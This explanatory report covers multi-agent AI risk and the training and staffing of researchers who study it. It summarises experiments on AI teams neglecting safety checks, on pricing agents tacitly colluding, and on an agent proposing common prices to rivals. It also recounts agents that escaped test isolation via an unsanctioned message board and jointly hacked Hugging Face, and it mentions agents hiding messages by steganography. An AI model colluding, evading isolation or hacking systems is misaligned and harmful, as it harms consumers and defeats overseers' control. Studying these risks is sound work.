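# Education and workforce development for research on multi-agent AI risk

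## Multi-agent AI risk and the people who study it

An AI agent is a computer program, now usually built around a large language model, that works towards a goal over many steps without a person approving each one. It might search the web, run code, send messages or spend money. No sharp line separates agents from ordinary chatbots, but researchers tend to keep the word for more autonomous systems. Companies now run many agents at once, sometimes as a team on one job and sometimes for different customers whose agents meet in the same market. Multi-agent AI risk is the risk of harm from the interactions among agents, as distinct from the faults of any one agent.

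Most AI safety research concerns single-agent safety, which is about making one AI system reliable and aligned, meaning that it does what its users or developers intend. Far fewer people study what happens between systems. Understanding what goes wrong there helps show how more people could learn to study it and who might employ them.

### How groups of agents fail

The usual starting point is the taxonomy in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), written for the Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity that funds research on cooperation among AI systems and people. The taxonomy sorts failures by whether the agents have the same goal and whether anyone wants them to cooperate.

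Miscoordination happens when agents share a goal but their actions don't fit together. For example, driving is safe if everyone keeps left or everyone keeps right, but not if some drivers do each. Hammond and colleagues tested a similar case with two copies of GPT-3.5, an old OpenAI model. They trained one copy on the American rule for emergency vehicles (pull over to the right) and the other on the Indian rule (pull over to the left). The pair failed in 31 of 40 simulated scenes, compared with 2 of 40 for copies without the extra training.

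Hammond and colleagues use "conflict" to mean much more than fighting. It covers any case in which agents with different goals miss an outcome that would have left at least one of them better off and none worse off. Suppose an AI assistant reserves a table at every restaurant in town so that its user can decide later and cancel the rest. That suits the user, but once everybody has such an assistant, nobody can find a table. Hammond and colleagues also cite a 2024 benchmark called GovSim, in which groups of language models had to share a fishing lake, a pasture or a limit on pollution. Even the best models sustained the resource in only 54 per cent of runs.

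Collusion is a form of cooperation that people do not want, and pricing algorithms can learn it without being programmed to. An algorithm that adjusts prices by trial and error can learn that undercutting a rival is unprofitable, which leaves customers paying more. German petrol stations began to adopt pricing algorithms widely in 2017, and studies found that margins rose by 28 per cent in local markets with two competitors.

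Hammond and colleagues list seven risk factors for these failures: information asymmetries (some agents have information that others lack), network effects (small changes spread through connected agents), selection pressures (training and competition favour bad behaviour), destabilising dynamics (agents that adapt to one another create feedback loops), commitment and trust (believable promises are hard to make, and believable threats can be misused), emergent agency (goals or abilities appear only in the group), and multi-agent security (new openings for attack appear).

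Hammond and colleagues think that better models might largely solve miscoordination, since more capable agents will be better at communicating and at predicting one another. They do not expect the same for conflict and collusion, because those problems come from the agents' goals, which a more capable agent may just pursue more effectively.

### Why safe agents do not make a safe group

The restaurant assistant did exactly what its user wanted, which shows that aligning each agent with its own user is not enough when users want different things. An error that would be minor in one agent can also compound as it passes through a network. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt showed in 2025 that an attacker can use two models together, each safe alone, to complete harmful tasks that neither would reliably complete. Developers mostly test their systems one at a time, which misses behavior that begins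 only when other agents respond.

Earlier work had found that teams of agents behave less safely than a lone agent, even in the easy case where all the agents run on the same well-behaved model and work together for the same employer. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) tested such teams to find out why and what would fix it.

Their standard team had one project manager agent, which divided the job into eight parts, and eight coder agents, which took one part each and could not message one another. For comparison, a single agent on the same model did the whole job. They repeated the experiment with five of Anthropic's Claude models, running each combination of model and set-up about 30 times.

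In one task the agents had to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. The instructions set a safety target of catching at least 95 per cent of sepsis cases and a cost target of at most $1,000 per patient on average. No program could meet both. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so meeting the safety target required treating at least 27 people at $4,000 each. That alone averages $1,080 across the 100 patients, before adding the $500 cost of discharging each of the others. The agents therefore had to miss at least one target, and the researchers compared what a team gave up with what a lone agent gave up.

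With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the team's program caught a share of sepsis cases about 59 percentage points lower than the lone agent's. The gap was 36 points with Opus 4.7 and 35 with Opus 4.6, but only about 5 with Opus 4.1 and 1 with Sonnet 4.6. The apparent pattern of better models making worse teams did not hold on the next task, a news recommender that had to trade page views against misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap on that task, 3 points, while the other four models had gaps of 12 to 17. On a set of consulting proposals, Opus 4.1 had the clearest gap. So a developer who has tested one agent cannot predict how a team of its copies will behave, and a team's good result on one task is weak evidence of how it will do on the next.

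Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, the social psychology term for bystanders each leaving a problem to someone else. Agents in teams were less likely than lone agents to run the finished program on real data, to notice that it was missing patients, and to try to fix it when they did notice. Controlling for these three behaviours reduced the average gap in the sepsis task from 24 points to 4. The explanation fits the news recommender less well, because the same behaviours appeared there but consistently accounted for part of the gap on only one model.

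The remedies that worked were organisational. The most dependable was to make one coder responsible for the safety of the whole system, with authority to change any part of it, and to have the manager write down the safety requirements before dividing up the work. Even that only partly closed the gap for Opus 4.6 on the news recommender. Group chat and peer review did not reliably help.

Srinivasan and colleagues point out that they studied only Claude models. They also took their tasks from work that had already found a gap, so the results cannot show how common such gaps are. Because the two targets conflict by design, a lower safety score partly reflects a different choice between safety and cost, and the researchers treat the lone agent's choice as the right one. That seems reasonable for missed sepsis cases, which the task describes as fatal. Despite these limits, the sepsis task is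 a counterexample, and one is enough to refute the assumption that alignment carries over from one agent to a team by itself.

In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another during testing communicated on an unsanctioned message board and together hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the incident for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026) describes agents coordinating towards goals that none could have reached alone.

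### Who studies these risks, and how many

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* has 44 authors, and the list is a fair starting point for finding people who work in the field. The authors include people from eighteen universities, among them Oxford, Carnegie Mellon, Toronto and Harvard, and from three AI companies, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta. Most of the rest come from nonprofits, including the Cooperative AI Foundation and the Center on Long-Term Risk.

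None of the 44 listed an affiliation with an AI security institute, a government body that tests advanced AI systems and researches their risks. Some of these institutes have since taken up multi-agent risk. For example, Singapore AISI's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) has a companion report on managing the risks of agents that includes "Multi-Agent Stability" among its ten principles.

Nobody has a reliable count of the people who do this work. The closest thing is *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025*, an annual survey that divides the field into research agendas and estimates the full-time equivalents on each (two people working half time count as one). It lists six agendas under the heading "Multi-agent first".

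| Agenda in Shallow Review | Subject | Full-time equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Theory for aligning multiple AIs | Game theory of how AI agents behave alone and in groups | 10 |
| Tools for aligning multiple AIs | Ways to test, audit and align groups of AIs | 10–15 |
| Aligned to who? | How AI can respect many different human values | 5–15 |
| Aligning to context | AI as a participant in human practices and institutions | 5 |
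| Aligning to the social contract | Values for AI drawn from civic deliberation | 5–10 |
| Aligning what? | Alignment of institutions and other units besides the single agent | 5–10 |

The six rows add up to 40–65 full-time equivalents. But the last four are mostly about whose values an AI system should serve, or how it should fit into human institutions, rather than about agents harming people through their dealings with each other. The two rows that match multi-agent AI risk, on theory and tools, total 20–25. Even that may be too high, because Lewis Hammond, Vincent Conitzer, Caspar Oesterheld and others appear in both rows. The survey acknowledges that its writers specialize in almost none of the areas and spent about two hours on each entry.

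*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), a separate count by organisation, estimated about 1,100 full-time equivalents in all of AI safety, roughly 600 in technical research and 500 in governance, policy and advocacy. It labels only two groups "multi-agent alignment", Conitzer's, with 8, and a company called Softmax, with 3. It omits the Cooperative AI Foundation. The figure for each organisation is what the post calls "an intuitive guess", based on team pages, LinkedIn profiles and published work. One commenter noticed that the estimates for past years had kept rising between editions and suggested that the current total might be 50 to 100 per cent too low, though the author attributed part of the rise to a change of method.

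Comparing the 20–25 with the 600 puts multi-agent work at about 4 per cent of technical AI safety research. The two figures come from separate counts with different boundaries, so they support little more than the conclusion that the share is small.

Better survey methods would help only to a limited extent, because the field has no clear boundary. An economist who studies collusion among pricing algorithms may never have described the work as AI safety. The same is true of many specialists in multi-agent reinforcement learning, which trains several agents by reward in a shared environment. Company staff are hard to classify from outside. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* puts all 30 of its Google DeepMind researchers under miscellaneous technical safety, although the Hammond taxonomy lists seven authors affiliated with that company. Many people also contribute only part of their time,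 which is how 44 authors can be consistent with an estimate of 20–25 full-time equivalents. The people who would describe their work as multi-agent AI risk research probably amount to something on the order of a few dozen full-time equivalents. Surely many more could work on it with some retraining, but nobody seems to have estimated how many.

### The staffing problem

Hammond and colleagues devote a paragraph to how governments and other bodies could support research on multi-agent risks. They suggest funding, research infrastructure, and prizes and competitions (including rewards for people who find undesirable behaviour), but do not mention training people. A year and a half later, the Cooperative AI Foundation's *New Memo* presented recommendations from a 2026 workshop with the Brookings Institution, an American think tank. It lists five areas for action: identifying agents, evaluating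 them together, monitoring them, reporting incidents and creating incentives for responsible behaviour. None of the five covers finding or training the people needed to design the evaluations and decide what the monitors should look for.

Research funding trains some people without anyone planning it, since a grant to a professor often pays for a doctoral student and a prize may attract a game theorist who has been studying auctions. But newcomers need experienced researchers to learn from. The core of the field has perhaps 20–25 full-time equivalents, and some of the same names appear on both of its main agendas. If a government doubled the research budget, much of the new money could be spent competing for the people who already do the work.

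## The skills that multi-agent safety research requires

The skills that multi-agent safety research requires are easiest to see by following one question from start to finish, such as whether AI agents that set prices for competing companies will keep prices high together without being told to. Economists have a well-developed method for answering this question. They build a simulated market, work out what competition and monopoly would look like in it, run the agents, test whether the agents punish price cuts, and assess how competition law applies to the result.

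### Do pricing agents collude?

*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) describes a simulated market that later researchers have reused. Two firms each sell one product and repeatedly set their prices simultaneously, which economists call repeated Bertrand competition. A firm that lowers its price attracts some of its rival's customers, but not all of them, and when both prices are high some people buy nothing. Each firm can see the prices from the previous round.

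The experiment depends on that last detail, which is easy to overlook. A selfish firm has a reason to keep its price high only if its rival would notice a cut and respond. If the rival can't notice, collusion in the economists' sense cannot happen. So even the first step requires game theory, especially the theory of repeated games, and enough economics to choose a plausible model of demand.

The second step is to compute two benchmarks, because a price is only high or low compared with something. The competitive benchmark is the Nash equilibrium of a single round, meaning the prices at which neither firm could earn more by changing its own price alone. A program can find it by letting each firm in turn pick its best price against the other until neither wants to move. The monopoly benchmark is the pair of prices that a single owner of both firms would choose. Calvano and colleagues combine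 the two in a profit-gain index:

Profit-gain index = (observed profit − competitive profit) ÷ (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

For example, if the agents earn 17 per round, while competition would give them 10 and monopoly 20, the index is (17 − 10) ÷ (20 − 10), or 0.7. The agents have captured 70 per cent of the extra profit that a monopolist could have made. An index of 0 matches competition and 1 matches perfect collusion. This step again requires game theory, plus some numerical computing.

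If the agents earned only 8, the index would be −0.2. That could mean they competed fiercely, or that they charged so much that customers left, so a careful researcher also looks at the prices.

The third step is to run the agents. Calvano and colleagues used Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning in which a program keeps a table of estimates of the long-run profit from each action in each situation. With 15 possible prices and a memory of one round, the table has 3,375 entries. The program tries prices and updates the table based on what it earns. For a single agent in a stable environment, this process is guaranteed to find the best policy under certain conditions. The guarantee doesn't hold for two agents, because each is learning while the other keeps changing. Calvano and colleagues therefore ran 1,000 sessions at each setting and checked whether the programs had settled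 down. Nearly all had, although at a typical setting it took 850,000 rounds on average. The index was between 0.7 and 0.9. This step requires skill in multi-agent reinforcement learning, including the habit of not assuming that results for one agent carry over to two.

A high index still does not prove collusion, because programs might also charge too much if they never learned to do better. To economists, collusion involves a scheme of rewards and punishments that makes price cuts unprofitable. Calvano and colleagues raise this doubt about a 2008 study by Waltman and Kaymak, two computer scientists who reported collusion among Q-learning programs. Some of those programs had no memory of past actions, so they could not have punished anyone, yet they restricted output even more than the programs with memory did.

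The fourth step is to test for collusion. Once the programs had settled, Calvano and colleagues forced one of them to cut its price for a single round. The rival cut its own price in response, and then both prices gradually rose again, usually within five to seven rounds. The program forced to cut its price ended up worse off in more than 95 per cent of cases. The researchers also ran the programs without any memory, which makes punishment impossible, and the extra profit almost vanished. Designing such tests takes experimental skill and enough theory to know which result would count against collusion.

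### The same question with language models

Language models don't need 850,000 rounds of experimentation, which few shops would allow, so they are more plausible as pricing agents than programs that do. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) put two copies of GPT-4 in the Calvano market with instructions to maximise long-run profit. They tested two prompts, each in 21 runs of 300 rounds. Both led to prices above the competitive level, but the prompt that mentioned that undercutting a competitor usually increases sales led to clearly lower prices than the one that stressed profit again. A later edition of the paper reports that the results also hold with GPT-5.2.

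A language model writes out its plans, so researchers can test whether those plans affect its behaviour, which they cannot do with Q-learning. Fish and colleagues rewound their simulations, replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war, and ran the next round again. Across 3,024 such replays, prices rose by about 5 per cent of the monopoly markup, so the notes affect behaviour at least a little. Few economics degrees teach the language-model engineering that such experiments require, which involves writing prompts, giving agents a memory and running them reliably in large numbers.

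Both experiments mainly paired an agent with a copy of itself, but real competitors are likely to buy from different suppliers. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) therefore mixed models from different companies. It expanded the market to four firms and ran each on the cheapest Claude, Gemini, GPT or DeepSeek model. The agents could not communicate. Each saw the last 20 rounds and could leave itself a plan and an insight, each up to 40 words long. Lee ran each of eleven combinations 20 times, for 200 rounds per run, and measured the last 50 rounds.

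Each unit cost 1 to make. The competitive price was 1.33 and the monopoly price was 2.05. Firms had an incentive to undercut the monopoly price, because each earned 0.20 per round at that price, while a firm that cut its price to 1.50 when the others did not would have earned 0.34.

| Firms in the market | Profit-gain index | Average price | Runs that settled, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Claude | 0.79 | 1.91 | 19 |
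| Four Gemini | 0.72 | 2.29 | 19 |
| Four DeepSeek | 0.24 | 1.51 | 14 |
| Four GPT | −0.15 | 2.62 | 0 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 0.92 | 2.08 | 20 |
| One of each | 0.02 | 1.41 | 5 |

The GPT row is an example of the trap described earlier. Its index is the lowest in the table, but its average price is the highest and well above what a monopolist would charge. In 14 of the 20 runs, the GPT agents drifted to prices that drove customers away, which helped neither the firms nor the public. Something similar happened in four of the Gemini runs, where all four agents opened at 3.00 and stayed there. They earned less than half the competitive profit but described a stable cooperative equilibrium in their notes. Someone who read the notes without checking the benchmarks would have reported successful collusion.

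Interpreting the results for mixed markets requires some statistics. Taken together, the mixed markets were not significantly less collusive than markets with a single model. The market with one agent of each kind looks much less collusive than the average single-model market, and on Lee's main test the p-value (the chance of a difference at least that large if mixing had no effect) is 0.017. But Lee tested seven mixtures, which makes it more likely that at least one would differ by chance. After correcting for this, the p-value is 0.117, so the effect of mixing is still uncertain.

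It is also debatable whether these agents colluded. After the first 30 rounds, when a rival newly undercut them, Gemini agents lowered their price in the next round only 22 per cent of the time and Claude agents 18 per cent. Calvano and colleagues found much stronger punishment. Lee still calls the outcome collusion. Fish and colleagues use a broad definition that covers any prices above the competitive level that learning algorithms reach without human design. On the stricter definition, which requires punishment, I think Lee has shown that some models reliably hold prices high, but not why they do so.

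Small changes in an experiment's set-up can change whether AI agents collude. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), which tested agents running a small DeepSeek model, two sellers took about 195 rounds on average to reach sustained collusion and four took about 542, while five did not reach it within 1,000 rounds. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) varied how firms connect the model to the market. Agents that saw the full price history, including the rival's prices, and chose one price every round could keep prices high. Agents that saw only summaries of their own profits, and periodically set probabilities for different prices, moved towards competition. Experimenters therefore have to know which details of a real deployment to copy, and an auditor who examines only the model and its prompt could miss the cause of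 a problem.

### What competition law says

The last step requires legal knowledge. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, forbids contracts, combinations and conspiracies in restraint of trade. Calvano and colleagues point out that antitrust policy typically targets explicit agreements. Agents that merely watch one another's prices have not obviously agreed to anything, even if customers pay as much as they would under a cartel. Bichler and colleagues therefore avoid the word "collusion".

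Some cases look more like an ordinary cartel. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026) describes a test by Andon Labs in which Claude Opus 4.6 proposed common prices to rival agents and later noted that its price coordination had worked. But it may be impossible to attribute intent to an AI agent in the traditional sense, and it may be hard to tell a tacit understanding from an explicit one when agents communicate through channels people do not normally read.

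Lee's experiment also raises the question of whom to blame for high prices. In the mixed markets, Gemini tended to keep prices up while its partners charged a few cents less, won more customers and earned more. A rule that punished whichever firm raised the price would therefore penalize a firm that gained less than the others. Changing the rule requires someone who understands both the economics and liability law. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) does part of this work by sorting the methods people already use against human cartels and matching them to possible interventions on AI agents.

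Companies will need some of the same knowledge. Fish and colleagues quote Daniel Glad, a US Justice Department official, who argued in 2026 that a firm cannot claim to take antitrust compliance seriously if nobody there understands how its pricing technology works.

### Who needs which skills

Other multi-agent risks require some skills that pricing does not. Hammond and colleagues propose several research directions that need security specialists, including secure protocols for agents that deal with one another, attacks by swarms of agents, security failures that spread from one agent to the next, and steganography, which here means agents hiding messages inside innocent-looking text. Predicting how an error spreads through thousands of connected agents requires network science, the study of how the pattern of connections in a system affects the behaviour of the whole. Preventing collusion,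 rather than only detecting it, requires mechanism design, the part of economics that designs rules so that self-interested participants produce a desired outcome.

The table below matches these skills to six roles. "Main" means the person should be able to do original work in the subject, and "some" means they should know enough to use it and notice a colleague's mistake. The entries are judgements based on the work described above, and they are much rougher than the NICE framework, which describes cybersecurity jobs in the United States.

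| Role | Game theory | Mechanism design | Multi-agent reinforcement learning | Language-model engineering | Network science | Security | Law and economics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theorist | Main | Main | Some | – | Main | – | Some |
| Experimenter | Some | Some | Main | Main | Some | Some | Some |
| Research engineer | – | – | Some | Main | – | Some | – |
| Security specialist | Some | – | – | Some | Some | Main | – |
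| Governance researcher | Some | Some | – | Some | – | Some | Main |
| Research manager | Some | Some | Some | Some | Some | Some | Some |

In the pricing example, the theorist chooses the game and derives the benchmarks. The experimenter decides what to vary and how to test for punishment. The research engineer makes sure that the calls to four companies' models (176,000 in Lee's study) all work and that a failed call is not silently recorded as a price of zero. The security specialist looks for hidden communication, and the governance researcher turns the results into advice for regulators. One person often fills more than one role, and few theorists would be equally good at everything in the first row. An auction theorist and a physicist who models epidemics could both do useful work there.

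The skills in the experimenter's row are the hardest to learn in a single degree, because experimenters need more practical skill with language models than the other roles do, and also enough theory to interpret their results. Research managers need broad knowledge but no speciality, yet AI safety organisations already have trouble finding them.

### What the textbooks cover

A student can learn much of the theory from existing textbooks. *Multiagent Systems* (2009) by Yoav Shoham and Kevin Leyton-Brown would make a good syllabus for a theorist. It covers games with simultaneous and sequential moves, how to compute equilibria, learning in games, voting, mechanism design, auctions and coalitions. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) by Stefano Albrecht, Filippos Christianos and Lukas Schäfer suits an experimenter better. It introduces reinforcement learning and game theory, then covers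 deep learning with several agents, practical implementation and test environments.

A student who worked through both books could build the Calvano experiment and explain the result. But neither book has a chapter on language-model agents, attacks against groups of agents, or competition law. The first appeared long before anyone deployed a language model as an agent. The second is recent but mainly teaches readers to train agents from rewards the researcher specifies. A company that sets prices with a language model usually buys a finished model and gives it instructions in English. Fish and colleagues found that the wording of those instructions affects the prices it sets, an effect that no textbook equation predicts.

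The gap exists in research as well as in teaching. The Singapore Consensus of 2026, which lists priorities for AI safety research and had more than 100 contributors, says that multi-agent research has made progress on avoiding miscoordination, conflict and collusion. However, it says the techniques "have yet to be translated to frontier AI systems", meaning the most capable general-purpose models. It also says that developers do not currently train language-model agents to deal strategically with competitors or adversaries.

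Peer incentivisation, in which agents learn to reward one another for helpful behaviour, illustrates the skills needed to apply a method from small simulations to advanced models. Hammond and colleagues recommend scaling it up to the most advanced models. In a small simulation, a researcher can train all the agents together from scratch for as long as necessary. A deployed language model may meet agents from other companies that it never met in training, and some of them may take the reward and offer nothing back. Making the method work would require someone who understands why it succeeds in the small simulation and someone who can train a large model without damaging its other abilities. If these are different people, each has to know enough of the other's subject to have a useful conversation.

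The contributors also warn that multi-agent failures are hard to demonstrate in a laboratory because they often emerge unexpectedly. They expect progress to come from a mix of theory, simulation, deliberate attacks and field tests. To prepare students for this work, a university could keep most of a standard multi-agent course and add a few weeks of practical projects. For instance, students could reproduce Lee's GPT result and explain why a negative index does not mean competition.

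### Specialists or retrained generalists

It is unclear how much of this work needs people who specialise in multi-agent risk from the beginning. Single-agent safety researchers already know how to test language models, and perhaps they could learn the rest in a few months. If so, the field could grow faster by recruiting them than by training new doctoral students, which takes years. If one in twenty of the roughly 600 full-time equivalents in technical AI safety switched, the field would gain 30, which is more than its present core.

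Lee's study is good evidence for retraining. He wrote it alone, taking the market setup from Calvano and colleagues and most of the prompt and memory design from Fish and colleagues. The experiment was also cheap. At the list prices in the paper, the models' output would have cost about $36 in total, excluding the cost of the text they read. Someone who already runs experiments on language models could repeat it without first becoming an economist, and could vary the number of firms or the models without developing a new theory.

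Some multi-agent problems need even less game theory. In the sepsis tests by Srinivasan and colleagues, no agent was bargaining or trying to outwit a rival, and the remedies that worked were organisational. A good single-agent researcher could probably have run that study after reading a little about how organisations fail.

The argument for specialists is that someone who learned the subject quickly may not notice a mistake. Even Waltman and Kaymak, whose study Calvano and colleagues call pioneering, used the word "collusion" for results that may have come from poor learning. A reader who looked only at the index in Lee's results would be misled. Both errors produce a clean-looking result, so more experiments would not reveal them. Finding them takes someone who knows the theory well enough to ask what the agents could remember or whether the customers had left.

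Reusing an established design is also easier than creating one. The pricing work could draw on decades of economic theory, but most of the risks in the Hammond taxonomy have no comparable foundation. For example, there is no agreed index of how far a group of agents has developed a goal that none of its members has. Developing one probably requires people who can spend years on the problem, and a short course is no substitute for that time.

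Nobody seems to have measured how long retraining takes or how good the resulting research is. My guess is that an experienced language-model researcher could run useful multi-agent experiments after a few months, provided that someone with deeper training reviews the design before the experiment and the interpretation afterwards. If so, the field needs many retrained generalists and fewer specialists. The specialists would still limit its growth, because one person can review only so many projects.

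An economist who understands repeated games may learn to run language models more easily than an engineer would learn the economics, especially now that AI systems can write much of the code. A team can also combine specialists so that no one has to master every skill. Fish works in engineering and applied sciences, Shorrer in economics, and Gonczarowski in both economics and computer science, so together they covered nearly every step of the pricing question.

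## Courses, fellowships and grants devoted to multi-agent AI

Someone who sets out to learn multi-agent safety, rather than coming to it from auctions or robotics, will probably start with the Cooperative AI Foundation. The charity began in 2021 with a $15 million commitment from the philanthropic funder Macroscopic Ventures, according to the foundation's job advertisement *Chief Executive Officer*. It now runs or helps pay for an online course, a summer school, a three-month fellowship and a doctoral fellowship, and it also funds research directly. Participants don't have to take the programs in order, but each one assumes a bit more background than the one before.

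### The online course

The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Introduction to Cooperative AI* is an eight-week course that requires little prior knowledge. Students spend 4.5 to 5.5 hours a week on it, including a 90-minute discussion group with a facilitator who works in the field. The 2026 course ran from 6 July to 28 August. Earlier students included an economics PhD student, a software engineer, a freelance journalist and a computer science lecturer.

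The course starts with game theory and large systems of agents, then covers the design of cooperative agents, the infrastructure they need, AI that helps people cooperate, and research that could backfire. By the end of the fourth unit, the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative Agents*, for example, students should be able to say what makes an agent cooperative, perhaps in the notation of game theory, and explain opponent shaping, which means acting in ways that steer how another agent learns. They should also be able to compare how different agents do in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do badly if both betray. In the last unit, the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Prioritisation*, students read one of the foundation's calls for grant applications and argue that another research area deserves high priority.

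The course takes 36 to 44 hours, or about one working week. That is probably enough for a student to follow a pricing experiment, but not to design one. Judging by their titles, none of the eight topics is about running language models in large numbers. The foundation does not seem to publish how many people apply, how many finish, or what they do afterwards.

### The summer school

More than 65 students and early-career professionals attended the Cooperative AI Foundation's five-day *Cooperative AI Summer School 2025* (2025) in Marlow, near London. Vincent Conitzer, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon, spoke about how AI agents might cooperate in ways that people cannot, and Michael Wellman of the University of Michigan explained why it is hard to evaluate agents that keep adapting to one another. Participants worked on team projects and presented their own research. In his account of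 the week, the foundation's managing director wrote that the field needs more people who combine strong computer science with game theory, as well as complex-systems researchers and social scientists.

The 2026 school was smaller and harder to get into. It brought 45 people to Toronto in August, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *‘Cooperative AI Summer School 2026’ Event Recap* (2026). The 2025 school had promised newcomers a firm grounding in the subject, whereas the foundation's *Cooperative AI Events* described the 2026 one as an advanced programme for people already working in or studying it. Applicants had to send something they had written in the previous two years on cooperative AI or a closely related topic, and a thoughtful blog post counted as much as a published paper. The foundation advised people who had written nothing yet to take the online course first, and said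 those who had already completed its curriculum with strong engagement might be invited directly to apply.

This seems a sensible use of limited places, and it makes the two separate programmes more like a sequence. However, an economist who is merely curious about AI agents can no longer attend the five-day introduction and is left with the online evening sessions.

Participants spent the second half of the week in teams, writing a project proposal and then looking for its weaknesses. Five days was too short to carry out the projects as well as plan them. The winning team asked whether changing what two bargaining agents know could produce a safe Pareto improvement, which is roughly a change to a game that makes the outcome better for everyone without anyone having to predict how the players will settle it.

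Cost is unlikely to keep many people out. The Cooperative AI Foundation charged students and independent researchers £275 and other professionals £550, including the hotel and most meals. It could waive the fee for people whose employer or university would not pay, and it offered bursaries for travel and visas. The limited number of places is a bigger barrier. On its page for the 2025 *Cooperative AI Events*, the foundation reported "many more applications than places" in the two previous years but gave no figures.

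The only published measure of the summer school's effect is from 2024, when 74 per cent of attendees felt more motivated to pursue a career in cooperative AI (Tilli, 2025, *Introducing CAIF's Impact Report*). They had already competed for a place, and feeling more motivated during the week of the school does not mean they will be working in the field three years later.

Some of them already worked in the field. Two members of the 2026 winning team, Matīss Apinis and Akash Agrawal, were doctoral fellows of the foundation that year, and a third, Nathaniel Sauerberg, had become one in 2025. The total number of places across all the programmes would therefore overstate how many newcomers they train.

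### Three months in Cape Town

The next step is supervised research. From January to April 2026, AI Safety South Africa ran the Cooperative AI Research Fellowship in Cape Town, with funding and research oversight from the Cooperative AI Foundation. Its partners were the University of Cape Town and PIBBSS, an organisation that brings people from other sciences into AI safety. The ten fellows came from South Africa, Sudan, China, India, Brazil, Singapore, the United States and Switzerland. The programme accepted about one in 100 applicants, according to the foundation's *Africa's First Cooperative AI Fellowship Draws to a Successful Close*.

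Fellows had mentors from universities and Google DeepMind, and research managers in Cape Town who helped with planning and careers. Oscar Duys and Joseph Low built Habermolt, a tool for testing whether AI agents can find out what people think and represent them faithfully in a debate among agents. Omer Abead designed a benchmark for testing whether an agent chooses correctly when to share private information with other agents. A benchmark is a realistic project for three months. Akash Kundu worked on cooperation that depends on how similar the agents are to one another.

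The fellowship ended with posters and a public showcase for more than 80 guests. The foundation's announcement links to an impact report but does not itself describe what the fellows did afterwards. The fellows finished only in April, so it is too early to know how many will stay in the field.

The organisers raised money on Manifund, a website for funding charitable projects, where they estimated a cost of about $20,500 per fellow. Stipends made up 46 per cent of that, or about $9,400, which is consistent with the $3,000 a month advertised in the University of Cape Town's *Shape the future of AI safety and human cooperation* (2025). Accommodation made up 10 per cent and research managers 9 per cent. Computing made up only 2 per cent, or about $400, because experiments like Lee's are cheap to run. A cloud company, Lambda, also donated some computing.

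The university advertised 12 places. When the organisers wrote their appeal, they had pledges of $130,000, enough for six fellows, and they called the small cohort their most urgent risk. They said they already had excellent mentors and candidates and could take up to nine more fellows. A lack of money therefore probably limited the cohort to ten. By the organisers' estimate, the other two places would have cost $41,000.

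An acceptance rate of 1 per cent is hard to interpret. The fellowship was open to people at any career stage and offered free flights and a stipend, so many of the thousand or more applicants may have had only a passing interest in the subject. The organisers say that some applicants had published at the leading machine-learning conferences, but they said this while asking for donations. Nobody has published how many of those rejected were good enough to join. If even one in twenty was, that would be about 50 people, or twice the field's present core.

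### The doctoral fellowship

A doctorate is the usual way to become a specialist, and the foundation has supported doctoral students since 2025. Applicants write a two-page research proposal on a problem in cooperation among AI systems, and they can study in any department at any accredited university.

The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Announcing the 2026 Cooperative AI PhD Fellows* (2026) reports 240 applications for 14 places, a 35 per cent increase on the first cohort. I use 177 as the number of first-cohort applications because this figure, from the foundation's *Announcing the 2025 Cooperative AI PhD Fellows* (2025), matches that increase. On that figure, the share of applicants who became fellows fell from 9 per cent to just under 6. Tilli's summary of the impact report gives 150 applications for the first cohort, which would make the increase 60 per cent. The 150 may be a rough early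 count, or it may leave out some applications for a reason the foundation has not explained.

The money has shrunk as the applications have grown.

| Cohort | Applications | Fellows | Most a student could get for living costs and tuition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 177 | 16 | $40,000 a year for living costs, plus tuition where required |
| 2026 | 240 | 14 | $40,000 a year for living costs, for the top 1 per cent of applicants |
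| 2027 | Open until 20 December 2026 | Not yet chosen | Nothing |

In the first two rounds, the $40,000 was a cap on a student's total stipend income, so a student who already had $25,000 from a university could get $15,000 more. One per cent of 240 is two or three people, so by 2026 most fellows received research budgets but no money for living costs.

The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI PhD Fellowship 2027* offers every fellow $7,000 a year for conferences and computing and $600 for wellbeing and productivity. Fellows also get small equipment grants, help publicising their work, and invitations to the foundation's events. The fellowship lasts one year, and fellows can apply to extend it if their research is still on cooperative AI and the foundation has the money.

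The foundation has stopped paying living costs and tuition without saying why. This year, it says, the fellowship will focus on research budgets and on contact with other researchers. The foundation may be short of money or changing its strategy, but there is no evidence that either is the reason. Its advertisement for a chief executive lists "building a diversified funding base" among the duties, which suggests that it does not want to depend on its founding donor. The advertisement also says that the foundation's activities may need to evolve, and the foundation plans to refresh its research priorities in 2027. The new chief executive, Brigit Goebelbecker, starts in October 2026. *CAIF Appoints First CEO* (Fernández Ashman, 2026) reports that Goebelbecker spent two years at the UK AI Security Institute while it grew from dozens of staff to hundreds, and that she co-founded a nonprofit that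 builds talent pipelines. The fellowship's FAQ says "not this year", so the stipends could return.

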